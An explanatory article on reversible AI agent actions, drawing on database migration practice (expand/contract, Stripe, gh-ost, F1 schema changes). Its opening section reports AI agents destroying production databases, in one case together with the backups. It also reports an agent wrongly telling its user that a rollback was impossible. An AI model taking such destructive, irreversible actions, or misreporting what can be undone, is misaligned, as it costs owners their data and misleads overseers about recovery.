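# Keeping the actions of AI agents reversible: what database schema migration can teach

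## What it means to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are programs that read or change files, databases and online services. The model writes a command or request, and other software carries it out. A wrong answer in a chat window has no effect until a person acts on it, but a wrong tool call takes effect at once, and some have destroyed data in live databases. Two bodies of work are relevant to keeping an agent's mistakes reversible. Software engineers have long experience of changing live databases without losing data, and AI safety researchers have separately tried to define an irreversible effect mathematically.

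### The Supabase incident of July 2026

A database's schema defines its tables, including their columns, their indexes (lookup structures that speed up searches) and their constraints (rules such as "every order belongs to a customer"). A migration changes one schema to another and converts the stored data where necessary. Many teams keep each migration as a file of commands next to their code, so that running all the files in order builds the current schema from an empty database. Teams also keep several copies of the whole system, called environments. Real users depend on the production environment. Engineers freely wipe the development and test environments because nobody minds losing the data in them, so many commands that are routine there would be disastrous in production.

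An agent emptied the production database of a developer's personal website on 28 July 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The database was hosted by Supabase, and the project used Prisma, a tool for managing schemas and migrations. The developer described the incident on Reddit, and the most detailed retelling is a Russian security news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). While reworking the site's comparison pages, the developer connected Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, directly to the production database and let it read the code, run commands and repair problems in the schema and content on its own. Within about ten minutes, the agent went from sending routine status reports to saying it had to stop and check for damage, and then admitted that it had destroyed the database. All 22 tables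 had lost their contents, including nearly 130 records of tools, 21 comparison set-ups, the user accounts and the reviews. Two of the tables, for blog posts and API keys (credentials that programs use to identify themselves), no longer existed.

The command responsible has a harmless-sounding name, `prisma migrate diff`, and reports the differences between two versions of a schema. When one of the versions is a folder of migration files, Prisma has to run the files to see what schema they produce. It runs them in a "shadow database", which Prisma's documentation page *About the shadow database* describes as a second, temporary database. Prisma starts with this database empty and replays the migration history in it. Normally Prisma creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards, but some hosting companies do not let programs create databases. In that case, the user must set one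 up and give Prisma its address.

The agent gave the production database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma then emptied production and replayed the migrations, as it does with any shadow database. The documentation warns that using one address for both "might delete all the data in your database", but Prisma shows no confirmation prompt before the wipe.

The news reports of the July incident rely on the developer's own description and logs. Prisma's account, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), explains how a wrongly addressed shadow database erases real data and cites the incident as proof of the danger, but doesn't quite say that this caused the loss. It adds that Supabase is the kind of host where users configure the shadow database by hand. Antipov and the AI Incident Database state outright that a wrongly addressed shadow database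 was the cause. The damage fits this explanation well. The project's migration folder was out of date and contained nothing about blog posts or API keys, so replaying the migrations would bring back twenty empty tables and leave two missing. A simple order to delete everything would not have left that pattern.

The developer recovered most of the content, but only part of it came from backups, which are copies of the data made earlier. The rest came from other places where the same information happened to survive, and the developer had to rebuild the site and refill the database. In *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), the security company Secure.com attributes the recovery to the luck that this particular data could be recreated.

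A customer of Railway, another hosting company, made the same mistake by hand. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, the customer, azarapersi, describes running `prisma migrate diff` with the production database's address in place of the shadow database's. The command removed every table from a healthy database with 66 applied migrations. The database served a live business, and the customer's plan had no automatic backups. Railway's automated support replied that the company kept no snapshots of customers' databases and could not restore the data.

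The same command, with one wrong argument, had the same immediate effect on two databases. One owner recovered most of the data, while the other had to ask the host for help that it could not give. If the command had been given the address of a real scratch database, nobody would have lost any data. Whether a command's effects are reversible depends on what it acts on and what people had prepared before it ran, so nobody can tell from the command alone.

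### Restoration and compensation

Undoing an action can mean restoration or compensation. Restoration returns the affected state exactly to what it was, while compensation is a later action that offsets an effect without erasing it. A refund is the usual example of compensation. The customer gets the money back, but both payments stay on the bank statement, and the customer did without the money in between. Much of the July recovery was closer to compensation, since a site refilled from other sources may serve its visitors equally well without holding the same records. An effect is irreversible when neither restoration nor compensation is possible.

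Exact restoration is a demanding standard. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a study that grades agents' actions by how far someone can reverse them, set three conditions for it:

1. Someone or something recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person stepping in.
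3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Many ordinary backups cannot undo an agent's action in full. Supabase's *Database Backups* recommends daily backups for projects that can tolerate losing up to 24 hours of data, and a service that can return the database to a chosen moment for those that cannot. Neither covers files stored outside the database, such as uploaded photographs, because the database holds only descriptions of them. If an agent deletes a photograph and its database entry, restoring the backup brings back only the entry, and the site then lists a photograph that no longer exists.

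The record also has to survive the action, so a copy gives little protection if the agent can delete it with the same credentials it used for the action. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Undoing an agent's action depends on whether a record of the earlier state exists, and the agent may be wrong about that. In *Remediation*, the software engineer Vanlightly recalls a case from July 2025 in which an agent told its user that a rollback was impossible. The user ran the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

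Under the condition about authority, whether an action is reversible depends on which person or program is trying to undo it. Many systems keep an audit log, a running record of who changed what, which may contain every old value that an agent has overwritten. An agent with permission to read the log but not to write to the affected tables can see what it destroyed but cannot restore it. An administrator with wider rights could restore the same data in minutes. The Railway customer had asked for recovery from the underlying disks, but even if a usable copy had existed there, only the hosting company could have written it back. By Waghmare and Sufi's standard, the data would still not have counted as restorable by the customer.

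Because of the condition about outsiders, no backup can undo every action. Vanlightly gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, which can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. Databases have the same problem, though less obviously, because data rarely stays in one place. A database's consumers are the programs, reports, jobs and people that read or write its data. Suppose an agent puts wrong amounts into a table of charges, and that night a scheduled job reads the table and emails invoices to customers. An engineer can correct every row in the morning, but the customers already have the invoices. The remedy for those is compensation, such as an apology, a corrected invoice or perhaps a refund. How much someone can still restore therefore depends on which consumers have read the changed data, and often nobody has a complete list of consumers.

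### When the old state is the wrong target

Even a perfect record does not guarantee a correct undo. Suppose a shop backs up its database at 11:50, an agent overwrites the product descriptions by mistake at 11:52, and the shop stays open.

- 11:55: A customer places an order, and the shop's software writes it to the database.
- 12:00: An engineer restores the 11:50 backup, and the order no longer exists.

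Restoring a database from a backup made before an agent's mistake returns every row to its earlier state, but it also erases any legitimate order a customer has placed since, even if the order had nothing to do with the mistake. The customer is a later writer, meaning someone who changes the same data after the agent did and whose work a careless undo would erase. "The same data" means whatever the undo overwrites, so if the undo restores the whole database, everyone who has added a row to any table since the backup is a later writer.

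Waghmare and Sufi produced this failure under controlled conditions with SQLite, a small database engine. An agent's tool created a table, and a later writer added a row to it. Deleting the table, the obvious way to undo the tool's action, also destroyed that row. The natural test of an undo, comparing the database with its original state, cannot detect this kind of loss. It would have passed here because the two states matched.

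The shop needs the old product descriptions plus everything that other people have done since. One way to get both is to restore the database into a separate copy. Databricks' *point in time restore* describes a service that builds a new copy of the database as it stood at a chosen moment and leaves the live one running unchanged. An engineer can then copy the old descriptions into the live database without changing the order.

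That works because the order did not depend on the mistake. If the agent had overwritten prices instead, the customer might have bought a £300 coat for £30. It would be wrong to delete the order or to keep it as though nothing had happened. Someone has to decide whether to honour the price or cancel the sale, and either choice is compensation. The longer a mistake stands, the more later events depend on it, so an action that was easy to reverse at 11:53 may be hard to reverse by the evening, even with the backup intact.

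### Harm and permission

Whether an action can be reversed is a separate question from how much it matters. If an agent deletes a clinic's appointment table at eight in the morning and an administrator fully restores it at noon, the deletion has been reversed. But for four hours the staff did not know which patients to expect or why they were coming, and restoring the table does not undo that disruption. An email to a colleague with a typing error in it is as irreversible as any other email, but it matters to nobody. An undo can also be incomplete in ways that don't matter. When Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table with automatic row numbering and then deleted the table, SQLite kept an empty internal table that had not been there before. Strictly speaking, the undo did not fully restore the database, but nobody would notice the difference.

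Banning all irreversible actions would therefore stop agents from sending email, and allowing all reversible ones would not have prevented the clinic's lost morning. Anyone deciding how much freedom to give an agent needs to know both how bad a mistake would be and how much of it someone could undo.

Whether an agent is allowed to take an action is separate from whether the action can be undone. In July 2026 the developer had granted the agent the access it used to run commands on the production database, but that access didn't determine what would happen if a command was wrong. An agent that renames a column during a ban on changes, then renames it back before any consumer reads the table, has broken a rule but done no damage. Permission to act also doesn't imply permission to restore. A database account can have the right to delete rows but not to insert them, which is a very bad combination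 for an agent because it can't put back the rows it deletes.

### Working in stages

Accounts differ on who should have prevented the July loss. Madden argues that such accidents are failures of tools more than of agents, and Prisma has since removed the shadow database from its new version. The company has a product to promote, but the Railway case supports the argument, since a person had the same kind of accident. Antipov emphasizes access more, because the agent could run dangerous commands in production with no isolation, restricted role or human confirmation. Both diagnoses seem right but incomplete. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a program with production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command. As long as people hand over those credentials, safety has to depend partly on how the agent behaves.

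People do hand them over, and agents increasingly set up the databases themselves. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that AI agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases.

Backups are necessary but a poor remedy for everyday mistakes, since they may be incomplete or out of date, and restoring them can erase other people's work. To avoid needing them, careful engineers change a live database in stages. They keep the old structure working while they introduce the new one, and delay the destructive step until nothing depends on what it will remove. Until then, backing out mostly means continuing to use the old structure. The question is whether AI agents can be made to work in similarly reversible stages, even when a single destructive command would finish the task sooner.

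## Changing a live database in stages

Engineers call this method expand and contract because the database first grows to hold both the old and the new structure, then shrinks to hold only the new one. The alternative is to stop the system, change everything together and restart it. In *Expand/Contract*, Hodgson (2023) objects that few companies now accept the downtime, and that nobody can update every customer's copy of a mobile app at the same moment. If something goes wrong, the team also has to reverse all the changes at once while the system is down.

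### Splitting a column of names

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in a 10-million-row PostgreSQL table called `users`. One column, `full_name`, holds values such as "Ana García", and the company wants separate `first_name` and `last_name` columns instead. Three services (separately running programs) use the column. The accounts service writes names when customers sign up or edit their profiles, the support service lets staff correct them, and the billing service reads them to print invoices. Replacing the column with a single command would break each service until the company updated it.

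The engineers begin by adding two empty columns:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users
  ADD COLUMN first_name text,
  ADD COLUMN last_name text;
```

PostgreSQL only has to record that the columns exist, so adding them takes milliseconds even on a large table, unless a long-running query holds a lock on it. Both columns must allow missing values, because the services still create rows without filling them in.

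The engineers then begin the dual write by releasing new versions of the accounts and support services that set all three columns whenever a name changes. The profile form still asks for one name, so the code splits it at the last space.

```sql
UPDATE users
SET full_name = 'Ana García',
    first_name = 'Ana',
    last_name = 'García'
WHERE id = 4217;
```

The three columns are in the same row, so one command can set them all, and the database applies either the whole command or none of it.

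The dual write only covers names that change from now on. A backfill copies the existing names, here 10,000 rows at a time:

```sql
UPDATE users
SET first_name = regexp_replace(full_name, ' [^ ]+$', ''),
    last_name  = substring(full_name from ' ([^ ]+)$')
WHERE id BETWEEN 1 AND 10000
  AND first_name IS NULL;
```

The last line skips rows the dual write has already filled. Updating all 10 million rows in one command would keep them locked until it finished, so customers editing their names would have to wait. With small batches, each lock is short, and the engineers can pause the job if the database slows down. The dual write has to start before the backfill, because otherwise the new columns would miss any name changed after its batch ran but before the dual write began.

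The engineers then check that the old and new columns agree:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM users
WHERE full_name IS DISTINCT FROM
      concat_ws(' ', first_name, last_name);
```

This joins the two new columns with a space and counts the rows where the result differs from `full_name`. The services can make the same comparison on live requests by reading both versions, using the old one and logging any mismatch. If the count is zero, the columns agree, but the split may still be wrong. For a customer called Li Wei, whose family name is Li, the code stores "Li" as the first name. The comparison passes because the two parts still join into the original.

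Now the services can start reading the new columns, one service at a time. Each switch sits behind a feature flag, a setting that changes what a running program does without a new release. The accounts and support services continue to write `full_name` as well. After some days without trouble they stop writing it. (If the schema requires a value in `full_name`, the engineers must lift that rule first, or every new sign-up will fail.) They wait in case a forgotten consumer still needs the old column, and then they drop it:

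```sql
ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN full_name;
```

Every step before the drop leaves the database usable by both the old and new versions of the services. The table below shows how to reverse each step. The times are rough estimates that assume the backfill processes 1,000 rows a second, or 10 million in just under three hours.

| Step | What undoes it | Time to undo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new columns | Drop them | Milliseconds | None, since they are empty |
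| 2. Dual write | Turn it off, or release the previous version of the code | Seconds to minutes | None, since `full_name` is complete |
| 3. Backfill | Stop the job and ignore the new columns | Seconds | Up to three hours of copying |
| 4. Compare reads | Turn the comparison off | Seconds | None |
| 5. Switch reads | Flip the flag back | Seconds | None, while every writer still fills `full_name` |
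| 6. Stop writing the old column | Resume the dual write, rebuild the outdated names, then flip the flag back | Minutes to hours | Little, if the new values fit the old column |
| 7. Wait | The same as for step 6, with more names to rebuild | Minutes to hours | The same as for step 6 |
| 8. Drop the old column | Copy it back from a backup | Hours, if a backup exists | Without a backup, everything that only `full_name` held |

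### Where going back stops being cheap

Switching the reads back takes seconds, but it works only because two services are still writing `full_name`. Suppose they stop on Monday. On Tuesday Ana García changes her name to Ana Ruiz, and 3,000 new customers sign up. On Wednesday someone notices that the billing service is cutting off long surnames, and an engineer flips its flag back to the old column. The switch is as quick as before, but Ana's next invoice is addressed to Ana García, and the new customers' invoices have no name.

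The engineers can still repair this without a backup. They turn the dual write on again, find the rows where `full_name` doesn't match the two new columns, and rebuild `full_name` in those rows by joining the new columns. It is safe to switch the reads back only after this repair.

After the drop, an exact undo needs a backup. In this example, joining the new columns would rebuild most of the names but get some wrong. If the support staff had since corrected Li Wei's entry, his name would come back as Wei Li. In a migration where the new columns held less information than the old one, no calculation could recover the rest.

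Backups also expire, so a drop that an engineer could reverse this week may be permanent next month. A cheap precaution is to copy the column elsewhere before dropping it:

```sql
CREATE TABLE full_name_archive AS
  SELECT id, full_name FROM users;
```

The point of no return is then the day someone deletes the archive.

Even during the dual write, the old structure can only hold values that fit it. Hodgson gives the example of a blogging site that replaces a true-or-false column, `is_published`, with one that has three possible values: draft, members-only and public. The code still has to store something in `is_published` for a members-only post. If the team then switches reads back to the old column, "true" would show the post to everyone and "false" would hide it from paying members. The site can avoid the problem by not offering members-only posts until the team is sure that it won't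 switch back. In general, a team can reverse a migration for longer if it delays using what the new structure makes possible.

### Parallel change and the Stripe migrations

The pattern comes partly from programming. Kerievsky (2010), in *The Limited Red Society*, demonstrated it as "parallel change", a way to spend less time "in the red", with code that fails its tests or does not compile. The programmer writes the new version of a function beside the old one, gradually switches other code to the new version, and then deletes the old one. Consolaro, Di Gioia and Santos (2019), in *Agile Technical Practices Distilled*, credit Kerievsky with the idea and name its three stages expand, migrate and contract.

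Needham (2010), in notes also titled *The Limited Red Society*, recalls that the programmer Kent Beck described a similar approach in November 2008. Since 2009, according to GitHub's *gh-ost* (2016), database engineers have had tools that build a changed copy of a table beside the original. The method matters more for databases than for code. Programmers can return to any earlier version of their code through version control, but a live database has one current state, and users keep changing it.

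*Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe* (Heaton, 2015) describes how engineers at the payments company moved every merchant's legal details from two existing tables into a new one. Whenever the code saved a detail, such as an owner's first name, in an old table, it also saved it in the new one. The engineers ran this for a few days, checked that the tables agreed, copied the older records into the new table and checked again. They then used a flag to switch reads to the new table, which anyone on the team could reverse immediately, and kept writing to both places for several more days.

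Heaton's team then stopped writing to the old columns and removed them in the same step, without the waiting period in the `full_name` example. Until then they could have reversed the change in seconds, but afterwards they would have needed a backup. They waited longer before removing the code that supported old calls. The software redirected these calls to the new table so that they still worked, and the engineers logged each one. They removed the redirection only after two to seven days with no logged calls.

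In 2017 Stripe's Jacqueline Xu described a larger migration in *Online Migrations at Scale*, this time of "hundreds of millions" of subscription records. Stripe had stored each customer's subscriptions inside the customer's own record and wanted a separate table for them. Willison (2023), in *Stripe*, lists four phases: write to both tables, move the reads, move the writes, and remove the old data. danielavornic, in *4-Phase Migrations (Dual Writing)*, gives more of the detail:

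1. New subscriptions went into both tables. For the backfill, Stripe searched snapshots of the database on a separate computing cluster to find the existing subscriptions, which kept that work off the live system.
2. The code read each subscription from both tables and alerted the engineers if the two results differed. Once everything matched, they started to use the new table's answers.
3. The engineers reversed the order of the writes, so that the code wrote to the new table first and then copied the change to the old one. The old table was no longer in charge but stayed up to date.
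4. The code emptied the old list of subscriptions each time it loaded a record, and a final job found and deleted what was left.

The fourth phase deleted the old lists gradually. If something had still depended on them, the first errors would have affected the few customers whose records had just loaded, and most of the old data would still have been there.

For the comparison in the second phase, Stripe used Scientist, a software library that runs old and new code on the same request and compares the results. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) explains why ordinary tests are not enough. Old databases contain faulty records, and users come to rely on whatever the system does with them. Programmers rarely write tests for faults they don't know about, so only real data shows whether the new code behaves like the old.

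Comparing the old and new databases can take longer than moving the data. Temporal's *Running out of runway* describes moving two tables that determine what the company charges its customers. Copying the data was easier than showing that the new database produced correct bills. To show this, the engineers ran both databases side by side for six weeks and sent every query to both. Customers received the old database's answers throughout.

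Stripe's more recent data-movement platform follows much the same stages, though it moves data between machines rather than between columns. Stripe divides its data among more than 2,000 shards, databases that each hold part of the whole. Morzaria, in *Stripe's Docdb*, reports that the shards handle over 5 million queries a second and that Stripe processed $1.4 trillion in payments in 2024. InfoQ's *Stripe's Zero-Downtime Data Movement Platform Migrates Petabytes with Millisecond Traffic Switches* (2025) reports that the system is 99.9995% reliable, which would allow less than three minutes of failure a year.

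The platform moves data by loading a snapshot onto a new shard, at roughly 1.5 to 2 terabytes a day, and then replaying every change customers have made since the snapshot. It compares the two shards before switching any traffic. Every request carries a version number, and the platform starts the switch by raising the number that the old shard will accept, which makes the old shard reject all requests for that data. Once the old shard's last changes have reached the new shard, the platform directs requests there. The switch takes two seconds at most, and the rejected requests succeed when the software retries them.

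The platform also copies changes from the new shard back to the old one, so the old shard stays current after the switch. The engineers can return the traffic to it until they turn off the copying and delete its data. They also use the platform to upgrade the database software, when being able to switch back quickly is especially useful. In 2023, Stripe moved 1.5 petabytes this way and cut its number of shards by about three quarters.

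### Tools that manage the stages

Shadow-table tools automate some of this work. They make an empty copy of a table, change the copy's schema, fill it gradually from the original and then swap the two. GitHub wrote one such tool, gh-ost, for MySQL, where many schema changes would otherwise block the table while they ran.

These tools differ mainly in how they handle rows that change during the copying. An older tool, pt-online-schema-change, uses triggers, small programs that the database runs whenever a row changes. A trigger updates the copy in the same transaction as the original, so both changes take effect or neither does. But the extra work competes with customers' queries for locks, and GitHub had seen it make a whole database inaccessible. The engineers couldn't pause the triggers either, because removing them would have left the copy without the latest changes. gh-ost instead reads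 the changes afterwards from the log that MySQL keeps for its replicas (servers that hold live copies of the database), so it can stop completely when the database is busy and catch up later.

GitHub's engineers can also delay the final swap until someone is there to watch it. Before they first used gh-ost on a main database, they completed thousands of migrations on replicas that served no users, and compared checksums of the original and copied tables.

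Swapping the tables is like switching reads in the `full_name` example. The old table survives the swap but goes out of date unless something keeps updating it. Guevara and Noach explain in *Behind the scenes* how the hosting company PlanetScale keeps it current. As soon as the swap is over, PlanetScale's system, built on software called Vitess, starts copying changes from the new table back to the old one. If an engineer drops a `title` column and regrets it, the system swaps the tables again, which restores the old titles and keeps the rows added since the first swap. Those newer rows have no title because the column didn't exist when customers created them.

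According to Vitess' *Revertible migrations*, an engineer has 24 hours to revert a migration, and can revert only the latest one on each table. A revert may also fail if data added since the migration doesn't fit the old structure. For example, after a migration makes room for larger numbers, a customer may enter one that the old column cannot hold. Vitess can't tell in advance whether this will happen. When ordered to delete a table, Vitess renames it instead, so an engineer can restore it with its contents for a while.

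A different kind of tool gives each version of the services its own view of the same table. A view is a stored query that programs can use as if it were a table. Reshape and Xata's *pgroll* are two such tools for PostgreSQL. For the split name, pgroll would add the new columns and offer two views, one with `full_name` and one with the separate parts. The engineer supplies one rule for splitting names and another for joining them. Triggers apply these rules to every write, so old and new services can run at the same time.

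In *How pgroll works under the hood*, Joan gives an example in which a new schema requires every user to have a description. An old program then adds a user, Bob, without one. Bob's description is still empty in the view that old programs use, but it is "description for Bob" in the view that new programs use. Rolling back removes the new view and its columns. This works until someone runs the `complete` command, which deletes the old version.

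Feature flags do a similar job in the services' code. They let engineers release new code before using it, and stop using it without another release. Engineers can release the code for reading `first_name` on Monday, turn it on for the billing service on Thursday and turn it off a minute later. In the code that *Technical Migration* presents, turning every flag off returns the system to the way it worked before the migration. In *Backfills should fail in minutes, not days*, Keleher suggests having the software turn off the new reads by itself when errors rise, since an engineer would do that first anyway. A flag only changes which code runs, though, so it can't bring the data in an old column up to date.

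### Why a down migration restores less than it seems to

Many teams write two scripts for each change, one to make it and one to reverse it. The reversing script is called a down migration. For the last step of the `full_name` example, the pair would be:

```sql
-- up
ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN full_name;

-- down
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN full_name text;
```

The down migration runs without an error and restores the column with the right name and type, but the column is empty in all 10 million rows. A tool that compares schemas would find no difference from the original.

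Reversing an addition can be worse, because the down migration itself destroys data. Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery* warns that "a rollback does not resurrect data" and gives the example of removing a new `displayName` column. Dropping the column deletes every display name that users have entered since the change. Prisma's new version has no separate down migrations. An engineer instead plans the reversal as an ordinary migration, sees a warning that it is destructive, and can edit it to save the column's contents first.

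OpenStack, an open-source project for running cloud services, stopped using down migrations. Its *No More Downward SQL Schema Migrations* argues that nobody was asking for down migrations, that developers hardly test them, and that many migrations also convert data in ways that are hard or impossible to reverse. It recommends restoring the database to a known good state instead. That is sound advice if the system is offline during the upgrade, but if it has stayed open, restoring the database would erase everything users have written since that state was saved.

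Down migrations are still convenient on a developer's own machine, and they can safely remove a column that nobody has written to yet. They differ from the automatic rollback that follows an error. Prisma's new version runs PostgreSQL migrations inside a transaction, so if one fails halfway, the database returns to its earlier state. Migrations that succeed but turn out to be mistakes are harder to reverse.

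### What the stages cost

Dual writes are much less safe when the two structures are in different databases. The guarantee that a command takes effect completely or not at all usually covers only one database. If a service writes a name to the old database and crashes before writing it to the new one, the two databases hold different names. The same can happen without a crash if Ana and a member of the support staff change her name at the same moment. One database may receive Ana's change last while the other receives the support change last, so each stores a different name and no error appears.

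Stripe's platform avoids this by letting only one shard accept customers' changes at a time. The other shard copies those changes from a log, in order, so it may be a few moments behind but ends up with the same data. The delay causes false alarms when the shards are compared, so Keleher recommends waiting briefly and checking a mismatch again before treating it as real.

A badly written backfill can also overwrite new data with old. The sample code in *Agent-Safe Database Migrations with Expand-Contract and Rollback Checkpoints* (negiadventures, 2026) reads 1,000 names into memory and then writes them to the new column one by one. If a customer changes their name in between, the dual write stores the new name in both columns, but the backfill then overwrites the new column with the old name. The post includes a query that would detect the mismatch, but it would be better to compute each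 value from the current row in a single command, as in the `full_name` example.

Deletions cause a similar problem when the new structure is a separate table. A customer may delete an account between the time the backfill reads it and the time the backfill writes the copy, and the account then reappears in the new table. Keleher's remedy is to leave a marker in place of each deleted row.

Turning a dual write off temporarily is also riskier than it looks, because names that change during the gap reach only the old column. If the engineers then turn the dual write back on and rerun a backfill that fills only empty rows, it will skip every row that already has a first name, including those that are now out of date. The comparison in step 4 would find these rows, so the engineers need to run it again after every interruption.

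Hodgson estimates that a full expand and contract takes an hour or two for a practised team that can release code at any time, and a month or two for a team that releases every two weeks. Large backfills can take days, and Keleher reports having had to start again more than once after finding a small mistake in the finished result. Trying the whole process on a small part of the data first would have revealed most such mistakes in minutes.

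Some teams never reach the contraction. Hodgson has seen several struggle to finish it, because they already have the benefit of the new structure and other work takes priority over the clean-up. The old column then stays for years. Every service that changes a name has to write it to both the old and new columns, and a new programmer may not know which version to trust. The company can still safely go back to the old column only if someone keeps checking that the columns agree. Without that check, a new service might write only `first_name` and `last_name`, and nobody would notice that `full_name` was out of date until they needed it.

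According to negiadventures, AI coding agents tend to skip the stages that make a migration reversible. They propose a rename or a drop as the first step, leave out the dual write and put the whole backfill into one update. This is one developer's experience, without any counts behind it. The temptation is understandable, because a direct rename takes one line, while the staged version takes several releases and a lot of waiting.

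### When a direct change is good enough

Many changes leave no old structure to remove, so they don't need the contract step. For example, engineers simply add a new optional column if it replaces nothing. They also skip the stages when making destructive changes outside production.

In production, the choice between small steps and one large change depends on the risk. Needham reports that when someone at Kerievsky's talk pointed out that small steps often take much longer, Kerievsky answered that changing everything at once may be sensible when the risk is low, although small steps make it easier to retreat if the work gets out of hand. Hodgson goes further and advises teams that can tolerate downtime to consider stopping the system. If only one program uses a table and nobody needs it at night, a team can stop the program, copy the table, make the change, test it and start again within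 minutes. Nothing writes to the table while the program is off, so restoring the copy before it restarts would undo the change completely.

Kerievsky also suggested making a change smaller before deciding how to carry it out. If all three services got names from the same shared code, the engineers would have only one place to update, and a direct change might be reasonable. They would still need to copy the `full_name` column before dropping it.

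## Why intermediate states keep old and new versions compatible

During an expand and contract, old and new versions of the software share a database and must not damage each other's data. Engineers can check this case by case with three services, but Google needed a more reliable method for F1, the database behind its advertising business, AdWords. In *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1*, Rae, Rollins and colleagues (2013) defined mathematically what makes a change safe and proved that F1 could add or remove any table, column or index through a series of safe changes.

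F1 runs on hundreds of servers in data centres around the world. They all read and write the same stored data, and each keeps its own copy of the schema in memory to interpret that data. The servers can't all switch to a new schema at the same instant, because F1 has no reliable list of running servers. Google can't stop the database either, since any downtime costs it revenue. So during every change, some servers use the old schema while others use the new one.

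### How adding an index corrupts data

Suppose F1 held the `users` table from the earlier example, and the engineers added an index on `last_name` so that support staff could search by surname. Underneath its tables, F1 stores everything as keys, most of them with a value. A customer called Tom Okafor would need three entries for his row and one for the index:

```
users.9001.exists
users.9001.first_name                Tom
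users.9001.last_name                 Okafor
users.last_name_index.Okafor.9001
```

Server B has loaded the schema with the index, but server A has not. Tom signs up through server B, which writes all four entries. He then closes his account, and the request reaches server A. Server A's schema doesn't list the index, so it deletes the first three entries and leaves the fourth. A search that relies on the index alone will still find Tom. Rae and colleagues call such a leftover entry an orphan. It remains even after every server has switched to the new schema, because Tom's row is gone and no later request will delete that row and its index entry.

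The opposite error is just as easy to produce. If a customer signs up through server A, it adds no index entry for the row, so a surname search on server B misses it. Rae and colleagues call this an integrity anomaly, meaning that the database lacks something its schema requires.

### The delete-only and write-only states

F1 avoids both errors by adding two states between "absent" (the schema doesn't list the index) and "public" (servers use it for everything). The table shows what a server does with the surname index in each state.

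| State | Customer signs up | Customer changes surname | Customer leaves | Staff search by surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Adds no entry | Leaves any old entry | Leaves any entry | Ignores the index |
| Delete-only | Adds no entry | Removes the old entry, adds none | Removes the entry | Ignores the index |
| Write-only | Adds an entry | Replaces the entry | Removes the entry | Ignores the index |
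| Public | Adds an entry | Replaces the entry | Removes the entry | Uses the index |

A delete-only index is useful only as an intermediate step. Jaffray (2026), in a commentary also titled *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1*, describes the technique as inventing states that mean nothing to users but connect one meaningful state to another.

To prove that intermediate states keep old and new versions compatible, Rae and colleagues first define consistency. A database is consistent with a schema if it contains every entry the schema requires and only entries it allows. A public index must have an entry for every row. A delete-only or write-only index may have entries but doesn't need them, because no server reads it. In every state, an index entry must point to a row that exists.

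A change from schema S1 to schema S2 is *consistency preserving* if, for any database consistent with both schemas, nothing a server using one schema does can make the database inconsistent with the other.

The data must stay consistent with S1, even though S1 is about to disappear, because servers that still use S1 are changing the data and can only handle entries that S1 describes. Server A's deletion caused damage because server B had written an entry that A's schema didn't cover.

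Adding the index directly fails the test after a single operation. An empty database is consistent with both schemas, but once Tom signs up through server B, the database contains an entry for an index that the old schema doesn't have. The same argument applies to a new column or table.

The staged route passes because each neighbouring pair of states is compatible:

1. **Absent and delete-only.** No server creates index entries, so there is nothing to orphan, and neither schema requires any entries.
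2. **Delete-only and write-only.** Servers in the write-only state now create entries. If a delete-only server later deletes the customer, it deletes the entry too. It may also add customers without entries, but the index doesn't have to be complete yet.
3. **Backfill.** When every server has reached write-only, all new customers get entries, and a background job adds the missing ones for existing customers.
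4. **Write-only and public.** Both groups of servers maintain the index in full. It is now complete, so the public ones can safely search it.

An index needs both intermediate states. Skipping delete-only would bring back Tom's orphaned index entry, and skipping write-only would let some servers add customers that others then fail to find. Some other changes can skip one of these states. An optional column can skip write-only because no row has to have a value in it. A new constraint, such as a ban on two customers sharing an email address, can skip delete-only. Servers enforce it on new data while a job checks the existing data.

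The background job also avoids the fault described earlier, where a backfill overwrites newer data, because it works from a snapshot taken at the start of the change and skips any row a user has altered since.

Checking neighbouring pairs of schemas is not always enough, because a transaction can last through several schema changes. F1 gives each row one or more locks, which here are timestamps that show whether anyone has changed the row since a transaction read it. Suppose the engineers move a column from lock L1 to lock L2, with a stage in between where servers check both. A transaction reads Ana's name under the first schema and notes that L1 is at time 1. Someone else then changes the name, which moves L1 to time 2 but leaves L2 at time 1. If the first transaction saves its work under the last schema, the server checks only L2, which has not changed, and overwrites the other person's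 change. Rae and colleagues prevent this with a background job that copies the later timestamp into L2 before the last stage begins.

### Holding servers to two versions at once

The proof assumes that servers never use more than two versions of the schema at once, and that those two are consecutive. F1 enforces this with leases. A server may use its copy of the schema only for a limited period, typically several minutes, and renews the lease by checking the current version in the shared store. If it can't renew, it shuts down, and other software restarts it on a healthy machine. F1 publishes at most one new version per lease period, so by the time it publishes the write-only version, every working server has reached at least the delete-only version.

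A slow write could still arrive after the lease on its schema has expired. Suppose F1 publishes the delete-only version at 12:00 and the write-only version at 12:06. A server prepares a deletion at 11:59, under the original schema, but the request stalls until 12:08. By then a newer server may have added an index entry for the same customer, and the deletion would leave that entry behind. F1 therefore attaches a deadline to each write. Spanner, F1's storage system, rejects any write that arrives after the lease has expired, and the server has to submit it again.

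A change that doesn't require reorganising stored data typically takes 10 to 20 minutes, because F1 has to wait out a lease period between versions. Rae and colleagues examined the logs of the AdWords database, which then had about 1,500 servers in five data centres, and found 19 schema changes in about ten weeks. Over 50 million operations ran during a change, and over a billion at other times. The median write took 107 milliseconds normally and 179 during a change, an increase of 67%, while the median read slowed by only 3.5%. The figures combine all 19 changes, so they don't show how much of the delay came from backfills. Most companies would probably still prefer slower writes to an outage.

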